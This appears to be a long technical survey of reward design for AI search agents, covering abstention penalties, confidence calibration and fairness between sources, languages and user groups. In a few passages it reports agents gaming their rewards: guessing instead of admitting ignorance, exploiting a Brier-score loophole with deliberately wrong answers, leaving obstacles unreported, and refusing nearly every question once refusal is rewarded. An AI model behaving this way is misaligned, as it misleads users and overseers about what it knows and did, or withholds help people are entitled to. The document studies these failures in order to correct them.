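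Once the agents had read the original article, they could usually resist the copies, giving the false answer in 25–34% of cases, compared with 70–85% without the article. The main problem was that the copies filled the top search results and the agents stopped searching. A reward that grades only how the final answer handles its sources would not correct this, because the error occurs earlier, during the search.

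Yang, Zeng and Li therefore reward the agent for retrieving the original passage. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 if the agent retrieved that passage and 0.25 if it didn't, with a separate bonus for finding the passage and the articles leading to it. Before this training, they fine-tuned the agent on example searches that went past the copies. With the complete method, 28.9% of answers changed, compared with 67.7% for an agent trained on the same questions for correctness. The examples seem to account for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning without them left the figure at 69.4%, while removing the discount for answers without the original passage made almost no difference. If an agent almost never searches past the first results, a reward has little good behaviour to reinforce. With eight false copies, the full method still answered only 16.7% of questions correctly.

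This reward measures whether the agent found one passage the designers chose beforehand. On the open web, nobody has marked the original source for each question, so designers would need some other measure of credibility. A score based on a list of trusted websites would be easy to compute, but would teach the agent to favour those sites over others just as good.

### Why a correctness reward favours guessing

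When the agent finds no good evidence, the most useful thing it can do is say so. A correctness reward discourages this. If the agent's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so guessing earns more even at p = 0.01. Yang, Zeng and Li cite Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the same argument about language models in general.

The effect appears quickly in training. Yang, Zeng and Li removed the supporting passages for some questions and told the agents that they could abstain. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training with an exact-match reward, it abstained on only 3–14%, depending on the run. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in a small test of 80 questions. The original model admitted that it didn't know in 18.75% of cases, while an agent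 trained from it for correctness did so in 3.65%.

The obvious remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k. Answering then earns

p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is above 0 when p > k/(1 + k). If the designer wants the agent to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, setting t = k/(1 + k) and solving for k gives

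k = t/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. For a confidence threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An agent that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. The right threshold depends on the use, because a wrong answer about a drug dose does far more harm than one about a film.

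### Keeping abstention from taking over

The formula shows which choice earns more reward, but ordinary GRPO can distort the penalty during training. Suppose four attempts at a question produce two abstentions and two wrong answers, with a penalty of 3. The rewards are 0, 0, −3 and −3, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With a penalty of 0.1, the rewards are 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, but the advantages are the same because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Yang, Zeng and Li prove that the size of the penalty always cancels when a group contains abstentions and wrong answers but no correct ones.

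A mild penalty can therefore have a large effect on hard questions. With a penalty of 0.1, which should make the agent abstain only below 9% confidence, ordinary GRPO led it to abstain on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang, Zeng and Li solved this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps a small penalty small. Their final agent abstained on 37.6% of questions whose evidence they had removed, but also on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, so its abstentions are only a weak sign that evidence is missing.

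A positive reward for abstaining has the same problem. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave their agent 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and only 0.05 for refusing to answer. Without any example searches to start from, the agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, whereas the same training without the refusal reward produced an agent that got 49.3% right. The cancellation probably explains much of this. In a group with one refusal and three wrong answers, the refusal's advantage is +1.73, exactly what a correct answer would get in its place. An agent early in training fails often, and refusing is easier than searching. Once every attempt is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no signal for the agent to learn to answer again.

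*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a general theory of this kind of collapse. Two groups have found ways to avoid it in search agents, both by making the reward for abstaining depend on how hard the question is.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues first measure p, the share of attempts in which an ordinary agent answers a given training question correctly. Refusing to answer that question then earns 1 − p^0.2, which is about 0.13 if the agent gets it right half the time and 0.45 if it gets it right 5% of the time. The exponent keeps the reward for refusing low unless the question is very hard. They also lower this reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raise it when the agent refuses less often. In an agent that had started from example searches, precision (the share of correct answers among those it gave) rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the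 share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

The agent may be less cautious under other conditions. Yang, Zeng and Li tested a released version with its usual prompt on questions whose evidence they had removed, and it never abstained. The gap between the two groups' results is so wide that differences in prompts or in how they count refusals may explain it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also point out a fairness risk. Models tend to have learned less about minority cultures and topics documented mainly in less common languages, so a refusal reward based on past success may train the agent to refuse to answer people who ask about them.

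Liu and colleagues judge a question's difficulty from the group of attempts, so they need no separate measurement. Saying "I don't know" earns 0.5 only if none of the other attempts found the right answer. Even with this condition, the agent gave up too early, so they mostly switch the bonus off until accuracy stops improving. After that, they withhold it when the attempts give many different answers, which they take as a sign that the agent is still exploring. Averaged over four benchmarks, precision for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51.7% to 57.8% and accuracy fell from 51.7% to 50.5%. When a 3-billion-parameter model received 0.5 for every "I don't know", it gave that reply to 53.1% of questions, and its accuracy was 30.6% instead of 44.8%.

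Liu and colleagues checked whether the 7B agent declined the right questions by comparing it with an agent trained only for correctness. The second agent failed on about 77% of the questions that the 7B agent had declined. The 7B agent's refusals clearly reflected its limits to some extent, but it also declined many questions that similar training had taught the other agent to answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

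With abstention, the agent either answers or gives the user nothing. A user might prefer an answer with a probability attached, and the designer would then not need to set one confidence threshold for everyone. However, it is difficult to make the agent report its true confidence.

Suppose an agent states a confidence c, and y is 1 if its answer turns out to be correct and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared error (c − y)². If the true probability of being correct is p, the average score is

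p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's reported confidence doesn't affect the last term. The first term is smallest, at 0, when c = p, so the agent's average penalty is lowest when it reports its true confidence. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.40 for a claim of certainty. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between c and y, an agent with p = 0.6 would do better by exaggerating, because the average penalty would be 0.48 for an honest report and only 0.40 for a claim of certainty.

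A Brier score alone has a loophole when the agent chooses its own answer. It can give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. The reward therefore has to include correctness as well:

R = y − w(c − y)²

Under this reward, an agent that reports its confidence honestly earns p − w·p(1 − p) on average, where p is its chance of being right and w is the weight on the confidence score. If w is 1, that equals p², which rises with p, so the agent does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If w is 2, an honest agent with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer, which earns 0. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* therefore recommends giving correctness more weight than the confidence score. According to the paper, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models with a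 combination of this kind.

Huang and colleagues use the Brier score as the whole reward for their X-ray agent. The loophole doesn't arise there, because the agent has to estimate the probability of one given finding and can't choose an easier claim. Allowing it to consult evidence lowered its Brier score from 0.491 to 0.442, and reinforcement learning lowered it further to 0.403. But always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the trained agent was still far too confident, even though honest confidence in theory earns the highest reward.

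Developers can also use confidence during training without asking the agent to state it. *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that a search agent assigned to the tokens of its answer. If these are unusually low, the method halves the attempt's weight in the training update. This reinforces lucky guesses less, while confident mistakes still count in full. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average exact match was 0.464, compared with 0.400 for Search-R1, but the method also changed how many documents the agent received for each query. It does not give users any more information about the agent's uncertainty.

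Agents can also fail to report problems, such as a page that wouldn't open, and neither a penalty for wrong answers nor a Brier score rewards them for reporting these. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI found more unreported obstacles in two tests of its new models. For a search agent, a designer could block certain pages, much as Yang, Zeng and Li removed evidence. Because the obstacle would be known, the grader could check whether the answer mentioned it.

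## How search agents favour some sources over equally good ones

Unfair treatment seldom shows in a single run, unlike an unsafe query or a bad citation. It can affect the sources an agent selects from, such as shops, hotels and publishers, which lose customers or readers when agents pass over them without good reason. It can affect users, who may get worse help because of the language they write in or something they mention about themselves. It can also affect people whose viewpoint the agent seldom reports. Of these three groups, researchers have measured the treatment of sources most carefully.

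### Comparing items that are equally good

If an agent picks more hotels from Booking.com than from Expedia, Booking.com may have offered better hotels or appeared higher in the results. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison that accounts for both possibilities. The study gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for academic papers. The agents searched the live web and saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. They could select as many results as they thought suitable, but they couldn't open the pages.

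An LLM judge checks each result against the requirements in the request, such as a machine-washable fabric or a price under $50. The judge is not shown which site the result came from. Two results in the same list form a matched pair if they come from different sites and satisfy exactly the same requirements.

To remove the effect of position, the researchers show the agent the same list repeatedly, rotated by one place each time, until every result has appeared once in every position. A list of ten results takes ten runs. They then compare the two items of a matched pair at each position. For third place, for example, they check whether the agent selected each item when it was third. If the agent selected only one, that item's site wins. If the agent selected both or neither, the comparison is a tie.

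A plain count of wins would flatter a site whose competitors agents rarely choose. Song and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors who have faced different opponents. It gives each site a rating β, with the average site at 0. Against an average site, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are proportional to e^β, 1 and ν·e^(β/2), where ν reflects how common ties are. The preference score is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss:

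τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

For example, a site with β = 0.5 and ν = 3 wins 25.4% of comparisons, loses 15.4% and ties the rest. Its score is 0.10, meaning the agent selects its items 10 percentage points more often than matching items from an average site. The researchers call a site preferred or dispreferred only if its rating differs from the average by more than chance would explain, and neutral otherwise.

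### Which sites the agents preferred

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. The four sites that appeared most often in each domain give 144 combinations of model and site, and 110 of them showed a preference. The median score was +15 points where the model preferred the site and −18 where it avoided it. The table gives the range of scores across the 12 models for some of these sites.

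| Site | Domain | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Shopping | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Shopping | −6 | +27 |
| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 | −19 |
| arXiv | Papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The models mostly agreed, so other agents may also pass over a site that one agent passes over. Of these 12 frequent sites, only Amazon and eBay were preferred by some models and avoided by another. The models also treated similar businesses differently. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com while half avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

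Song and colleagues then paired items that differed by one requirement, and counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one. The agent selected the worse item a median of 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from a dispreferred site. The figure was 2% when the sites were swapped and 19% when both sites were neutral.

This contrast probably overstates the influence of the site's name. The researchers classified the sites using the same runs, so if agents favoured an item for a reason the judge didn't check, that could both raise its site's score and help the item win these comparisons. The dispreferred sites also include Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, where a post may mention every feature the user wants without offering anything for sale. Items that meet the same requirements can also differ. The judge counts any hotel within 1.5 kilometres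 of a landmark as close to it, so one of two matched hotels may be much more convenient.

### Hiding and changing the name

Song and colleagues isolated the name's effect by showing 11 of the models the same search results, first with web addresses and site names hidden and then with them restored. Restoring them raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of disfavoured sites by 5.9. In nine models, the address alone accounted for over 80% of the change, so removing site names from the text but leaving the addresses visible would have little effect.

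In another experiment, the researchers matched an item from a preferred site with one from a disfavoured site, then swapped their addresses while leaving the titles and snippets unchanged. They showed each version in both orders and had the agent choose one item. In all three domains, all 12 models chose the same text more often when it had the preferred address, and 33 of the 36 differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The differences ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for shopping, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for accommodation. Llama-4-Maverick had the largest difference, choosing the product with the preferred address 82% of the time.

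Only the addresses changed, so the difference must come from what the model associates with them. However, the agent had to choose exactly one item, which may make the effect larger than in an ordinary search, where it can select both.

### How a source becomes a shortcut

A site's name can be a useful clue to how well its items meet the requirements. Among each model's 20 most frequent sites, those whose items met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for papers. If a similar pattern held in training, models may have learned to judge an item by its site instead of checking the item itself.

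Song and colleagues tested whether training can teach this habit. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, the method COMPASS uses. Each training example contained a request and two real products, one of which met exactly one more requirement than the other. The preferred response always selected that product. The researchers removed the real site names and assigned invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis, so that the models started with no existing preference for any of them.

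Three versions of the training data used the same 5,000 pairs of products and the same preferred choices. They differed only in how often the better product had the invented name Kelto, which was in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs. The researchers then tested the models on new requests with two products that satisfied the same requirements, and showed each product under both names and in both positions. A model whose choices depended only on the products would choose Kelto half the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other pairs of invented names, and then with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

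| How often the source had the better product in training | Invented source chosen in the test | Amazon chosen in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% of pairs | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The training labels always favoured the better product, regardless of source, but the models still learned to favour the source usually paired with the better product. Training on balanced pairs removed almost all of the existing preference for Amazon, and training on reversed pairs produced a stronger preference against it. The test used the same two-product format as the training, so it doesn't show whether the models trained on balanced pairs would also be impartial in a full search.

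### What a reward for quality alone teaches

A reward based only on quality can produce source preference even if it grades every item correctly. Suppose an agent earns 1 for selecting the better of two products and 0 otherwise, and Amazon has the better one in 80% of the training questions. In half of the questions the snippets show which product is better, and in the other half the agent has to guess. An agent that ignores the sellers' names and guesses at random earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. One that always picks Amazon earns 0.8. One that reads the snippets and picks Amazon when they don't show which is better earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so training favours this last strategy.

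On these questions, the habit of picking Amazon helps users too. It becomes unfair when two products are equally good, because Amazon gets every sale, and harmful if the other shops improve after training ends. GRPO may not correct it, because a group in which every attempt wrongly picks Amazon provides no training signal. Song and colleagues trained on single choices with direct preference optimisation, so applying their result to reinforcement learning over whole searches is an inference. However, nothing in outcome rewards would prevent the same shortcut.

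Agents rely more on a result's source when other information is missing. Song and colleagues noticed agents assuming that an item from Walmart was probably cheap when the snippet gave no price. They tested five models on matched products, and the models chose the one from the preferred site 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same acceptable price to both products lowered this by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the figure by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another, which may be false. Agents that can open pages could look up the price instead, so rewarding them for checking missing details might reduce source preference without targeting it directly.

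### Well-known brands

Search agents can also favour popular brands. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, repeatedly asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity Sonar 80 Italian shopping questions, with web search on and off, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for it on Google. With web search on, the most popular fifth of the brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the engine and on whether the researchers counted mentions or citations.

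Web search didn't reduce this advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. This may be partly because models search for brands they learned about in training. In travel, GPT's first search named 45% of the most popular brands that its answers later mentioned, but only 7% of the least popular ones. Rewarding the agent for choosing fairly among its results wouldn't help a brand that its queries had already left out.

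This comparison can't rule out that popular brands also sell better products. Monaco and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which four models ranked five product pages without web search. They changed the names on one page and kept the rest of its text the same. The page's average rank, where 1 is best, was 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. A better-known real brand did not rank significantly higher than a less-known one when each was put on the same page. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a disadvantage for unfamiliar brands than of an advantage for the most famous. Rewriting the page without changing its facts improved its rank by only about 0.02 positions, so a new company can't easily overcome this disadvantage through better wording.

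### Viewpoints and users

Source preference can also affect which political views reach the user. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 events. For each event, the models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, with the outlets' names hidden, visible or swapped. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Right-leaning stories did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the apparent political bias was therefore a preference for certain publishers. Telling the models not to be biased did little and sometimes strengthened the preference.

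The direction of political slant in agents' citations varies. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic service and found that, when it searched the open web, 57% of the news references that could be matched to survey data went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, though an outlet's audience is only a rough guide to the slant of a particular article. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), agents cited more right-leaning articles for users who described themselves as Republican or said they distrusted the media. Describing oneself as a Democrat had a small effect in the other direction, but it was clear only under some ways of scoring the citations.

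The best evidence that search agents serve some users worse than others concerns language. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview the same three mental health questions in seven languages. Answers in English cited 12.3 sources on average, and answers in the other languages cited 9.2. ChatGPT's average fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers cited nothing. Perplexity's average stayed between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language, so such a gap isn't inevitable. More citations don't necessarily make a better answer, but accuracy can also vary with language. In *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 200 search tasks in English, Chinese and a third language, and one model's accuracy varied by 11.5 percentage points with the language of the question.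 Neither English nor Chinese was best for every model.

Search agents can miss pages in other languages when the user writes in English. In one test in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), an agent answered 42.9% of questions correctly when the evidence was in English, but 18.4% on average when it had been translated into other widely used languages. When given the evidence directly, the agent answered over 90% of questions correctly in Chinese and French, so most of the loss came from failing to find the pages. A reward can improve the agent's queries, but it can't fix a search engine that ranks those pages too low.

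An agent can treat users differently without being unfair. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) measures how much more expensive an agent's recommendations are for richer users than for poorer users who make the same request. Cheaper recommendations could save poorer users money or hide options they would have wanted, and the price difference alone doesn't show which.

### When a preference is justified

Preferring a source makes sense when its name conveys useful information missing from the search result. A snippet rarely shows whether a shop honours refunds or whether other scientists have reviewed a paper. The agents' preference for arXiv over Medium when looking for papers is easy to defend for this reason, and some of the preferences Khan and colleagues measured vary sensibly with the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer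 vision papers.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a similar ranking when sources contradict each other. They invented the sources and the facts so that the 13 models they tested had only the type of source to go on. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. This ranking is a reasonable starting point, but repeating a claim from a lower-ranked source could reverse it. Khan and colleagues also found that models treat the same credential inconsistently, weighing a publisher's age differently when the prompt gives it in years rather than as a founding date.

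A justified preference should therefore be about as strong as the evidence for it, and it should weaken when the agent learns what it had been guessing. The preference for Walmart partly meets this standard, since it weakened when the price was shown. When the better item came from a less favoured site, the agents often chose an item that failed one of the user's stated requirements. This is harder to defend, because the favoured site's hidden advantages would have to matter more to the user than something the user asked for.

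It is harder to judge whether agents should avoid unfamiliar brands. A careful shopper might also hesitate over a company with no record, and the models in Monaco and colleagues' experiment had no evidence that the invented brand was reliable. But if agents always act on that doubt, a good new company will struggle to win the customers it needs to build a record. Counts of selections or citations don't show which preferences are deserved, a limit that *Answer Bubbles* (2026) acknowledges in its own audit of five search systems. A designer would also need evidence of later outcomes, such as returned products, cancelled bookings or retracted papers.

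## Turning fairness into a reward signal

Suppose a search agent chooses between websites A and B in 100 matched pairs, where the two items in each pair suit the user equally well. It picks A 70 times and B 30 times, so A's share exceeds B's by 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Switching one choice from A to B would only shrink the gap to 0.38. No single choice is wrong, so a reward that scores one trajectory at a time has nothing to penalise.

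Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, show that the difficulty is one of principle. In their simplest example, one action gives a point to one person and the other gives a point to someone else. The best fixed policy for making the worse-off person as well off as possible is to take each action half the time. A single action doesn't show whether the agent is following that policy or always favouring the same person.

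A designer can look for a usable fairness signal in a pair of runs, a batch of runs, the results for groups of users, the model that assigns the rewards, or the documents the agent receives. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a search agent trained with an explicit fairness reward. Researchers have tested exposure terms on rankers, group objectives on language models and in simulations, fair reward models on chat models, and fair document selection on systems that retrieve once and then answer. They have also measured bias in search agents by swapping names, but apparently haven't used name swaps to train those agents.

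### Swapping only the name

Song and colleagues measured the effect of a site's name by exchanging the addresses of two search results and leaving the text alone. The same exchange could provide a training signal, which we can call swap consistency. A program runs the agent on the original results and on the swapped version, and computes

penalty = λ · | P(picks item x | x has name A) − P(picks item x | x has name B) |

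where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent picks a certain toaster in three of four attempts under A's name and in one of four under B's, the difference is 0.50. The program would then deduct the penalty from the attempts that picked whichever item had the favoured name.

This signal requires no judgement about quality, because the toaster is the same both times. It also appears within a single question. But measuring it takes roughly twice as many attempts, and small samples are unreliable. An agent that chose between two items at random would show a difference of 0.50 or more in 29% of such tests.

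An agent that always picks the first result is perfectly consistent, so the penalty only makes sense alongside a reward for good choices. The signal also penalizes every effect of a name, even when an agent trusts a medical journal more than an anonymous forum, so the designer has to decide beforehand which names should make no difference. If the agent can open pages, it may discover the real site behind a swapped address.

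Testing fairness by swapping a detail about the user is even harder. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires that a woman would have the same chance of being hired if she were a man. Testing this requires knowing what else about her would have been different, such as her work history, but changing one word in a prompt leaves those other details the same.

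### Measuring exposure over a batch

Search-ranking researchers studied fairness between sources long before search agents existed. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), Singh and Joachims pointed out that an item's position determines how much attention it gets, and proposed randomizing the order so that exposure matches relevance. Suppose source A's page satisfies users with probability 0.80 and source B's with probability 0.78. A ranker that always puts the better page first gives A every top position. If the ranker instead divides the top positions in proportion to relevance, A gets 0.80/1.58, or 50.6%, of them, and users who read only the top page are satisfied about one percentage point less often. Singh and Joachims's *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) added fairness constraints to the training of rankers by reinforcement learning.

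Fairness is easier for a ranker than for a search agent, because a single ranking already divides exposure among many sources. An agent that opens only one page gives that page all the exposure, so a program has to add up exposure over many runs.

Write a = +1 when the agent picks A from a matched pair and −1 when it picks B. The exposure gap is the average,

g = (1/N) · Σ a_i

which is 0.40 in the opening example. The obvious step is to deduct λ·|g| from every run in the batch. With GRPO, this does nothing. All attempts at a question lose the same amount, the group's mean falls by that amount too, and the advantages stay as they were.

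The program therefore has to adjust each attempt's reward according to its contribution to the gap. One way is to add −λ·g·a_i to the reward, which lowers it for choosing the over-selected site, A, and raises it for choosing B. With λ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.40, the change is 0.2 in either direction. If four attempts at a question all select a suitable item, two from each site, their rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1.

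GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a problem here, as it did with penalties for wrong answers. If the gap were only 0.02, the rewards would be 0.99, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.01, and the advantages would again be −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training would push as hard against a trivial imbalance as against a large one, and could easily overshoot. Cousins and colleagues found a similar problem in their two-action example, where a standard planning method that kept correcting for its previous policy could swing between always favouring one person and always favouring the other. Leaving out the division, as Yang, Zeng and Li did for abstention, would help here.

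Even then, the signal depends on variation within each group of attempts. If the agent always picks A on 70 questions and always picks B on the other 30, no group contains both choices for GRPO to compare.

Measuring the gap also requires a large batch of matched pairs and a judge to confirm that the items match. Without matching, the fairness term would penalise the agent for choosing a site that had the better item. The batch must be large because, with only 20 pairs, an impartial agent would show a gap of 0.3 or more about 26% of the time by chance. Cimpean and colleagues compute fairness over a sliding window of recent decisions, which provides more data than a single moment would. For a search agent, a short window would give noisy estimates, and a long one would include choices the agent made before training changed its policy.

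A gap of zero does not prove that an agent is impartial, either. An agent that picks A for all 50 pairs of electronics and B for all 50 pairs of clothes has balanced exposure, but every choice may depend on the name. Swapping the names would show whether they do. Conversely, an agent that ignores names but prefers the first result passes the swap test, yet still mostly selects whichever site the search engine ranks first.

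### Comparing results for groups of users

When the concern is users, each run can keep its ordinary reward and the designer can change how the results add up. A welfare function turns the average results of several groups, v_1 to v_g, into one number to maximise. Cousins and colleagues describe a family of them:

W_p = ( (1/g) · Σ v_i^p )^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the plain average. As p falls, the groups with the worst results count for more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for two groups is the square root of the product of their results. As p approaches negative infinity, only the worst-off group matters.

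Suppose three agents answer questions in two languages with the accuracies below. The choice of function decides which agent is best.

| Agent | Language 1 | Language 2 | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.700** | 0.671 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.680 | **0.680** | 0.66 |
| Z | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.670 | 0.670 | **0.67** |

To train with such a function, the program can weight each group's questions by how much an improvement in that group would raise W. For the geometric mean, the weight is proportional to 1/v_i, so in agent X's training a gain in the second language would count 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 times as much as an equal gain in the first. The weight has to multiply the advantage, because GRPO's normalisation would cancel a weight applied to the rewards.

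This solves the problem of assigning blame to individual runs, since each run is scored on its own question. But it needs a group label for every question and a reliable estimate of each group's results. The worst-off version can also direct all the training effort at a group that is difficult or impossible to satisfy, as Cousins and colleagues point out. If the search engine indexes almost no pages in a language, no query will help its speakers much, and training would keep focusing on them while neglecting everyone else.

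Some evidence comes from two methods for training language models, neither of which involves search. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that keeps raising the weight of whichever demographic group currently has the highest loss. On one fairness benchmark, this version narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% compared with the ordinary method, with the same average win rate. *EQPO* (2025) adapts GRPO so that medical models that read both images and text perform more evenly across patients of different genders and ages.

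### Making the reward model fair

A reward model learns from human preferences, and its errors may fall unevenly on different groups. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness constraints to the reward model's training.

Each training example contains a prompt, a response that people preferred and one they rejected. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that it agrees with the people:

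p = σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The simplest constraint, called demographic parity, limits how far the average of p may differ between groups. If the average is 0.80 for prompts about women and 0.70 for prompts about men, the gap is 0.10, which breaks a limit of 0.05. Training then increases the weight of the penalty until the gap shrinks. A second version, equalised odds, compares the groups separately for the pairs the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly. A third compares them within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in an educational setting. Choi and colleagues call this last one counterfactual fairness, though it compares groups and does not ask what would happen if one person's attribute changed.

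To save computation, they compare each group only with one reference group, so ten groups need 9 comparisons instead of 45. This gives a looser guarantee, because two groups that each differ from the reference by 0.05, in opposite directions, differ from each other by 0.10.

The experiments used three small chat models and PRISM, a set of preferences labelled with people's demographic attributes. One test was BBQ, which includes ambiguous questions that don't give enough information to answer. A model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The table gives the bias score on those questions, where 0 is unbiased.

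| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Parity within an allowed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on the same questions fell by at most 1.3 percentage points and sometimes rose. But the comparison is with the original language model, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so part of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraint. In a second test, the reward model chose the best of ten responses to prompts about many kinds of people. For Gemma, the chosen responses had toxicity scores 54% to 81% lower than unselected ones, but for the other two models the reduction was less than 10%.

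In these tests, the reward model either picked a multiple-choice answer or selected among finished responses. Choi and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on their reward is at least as fair, up to a small error, as one trained on an unconstrained reward. Their benchmarks do not test that claim for an agent that acts over many steps. By contrast, *BiasGRPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Phi-2, a 3-billion-parameter language model, with a reward model for social bias. GRPO reduced several forms of bias more than PPO or direct preference optimisation did, and the model kept its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

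A fair grader would not be enough to stop a model from favoring some sources. Song and colleagues' models learned their preference from an uneven mix of questions, even though the labels were impartial, and constraining the grader does not change that mix. Their balanced training data covered only single choices between two products, but it is the closest anyone has come to training fairness between sources into a model that selects search results.

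### Choosing the documents instead

A designer can also leave the model unchanged and control what it reads. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this for systems that retrieve once. (They and Choi's group both abbreviate their methods to FARO, but the two are unrelated.)

The test questions each have two equally plausible answers. In the political set, one answer leans left and the other right. In the gender set, one answer is a man and the other a woman, for example when the model is asked who did influential work as a philosopher. The bias score is the average over all answers, with +1 for each right-leaning or female answer, −1 for each left-leaning or male one and 0 for a refusal. A political score of −0.47 with no refusals means the model chose the left-leaning answer 73.5% of the time.

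The method first measures how strongly each document sways the model. Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of documents at each position in the prompt and fitted a straight-line formula,

output bias ≈ Σ w_p · E_p + b

where E_p is the average slant of the documents at position p, w_p is the model's sensitivity to that position and b covers its own leaning. They then looked for the most relevant documents that would keep the predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1.

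That limit applies to the whole set of questions, which is the obstacle from the opening example again. Their solution is to put a price on slant. For each question, the program maximises

relevance − (μ/|Q|) · w_p · a

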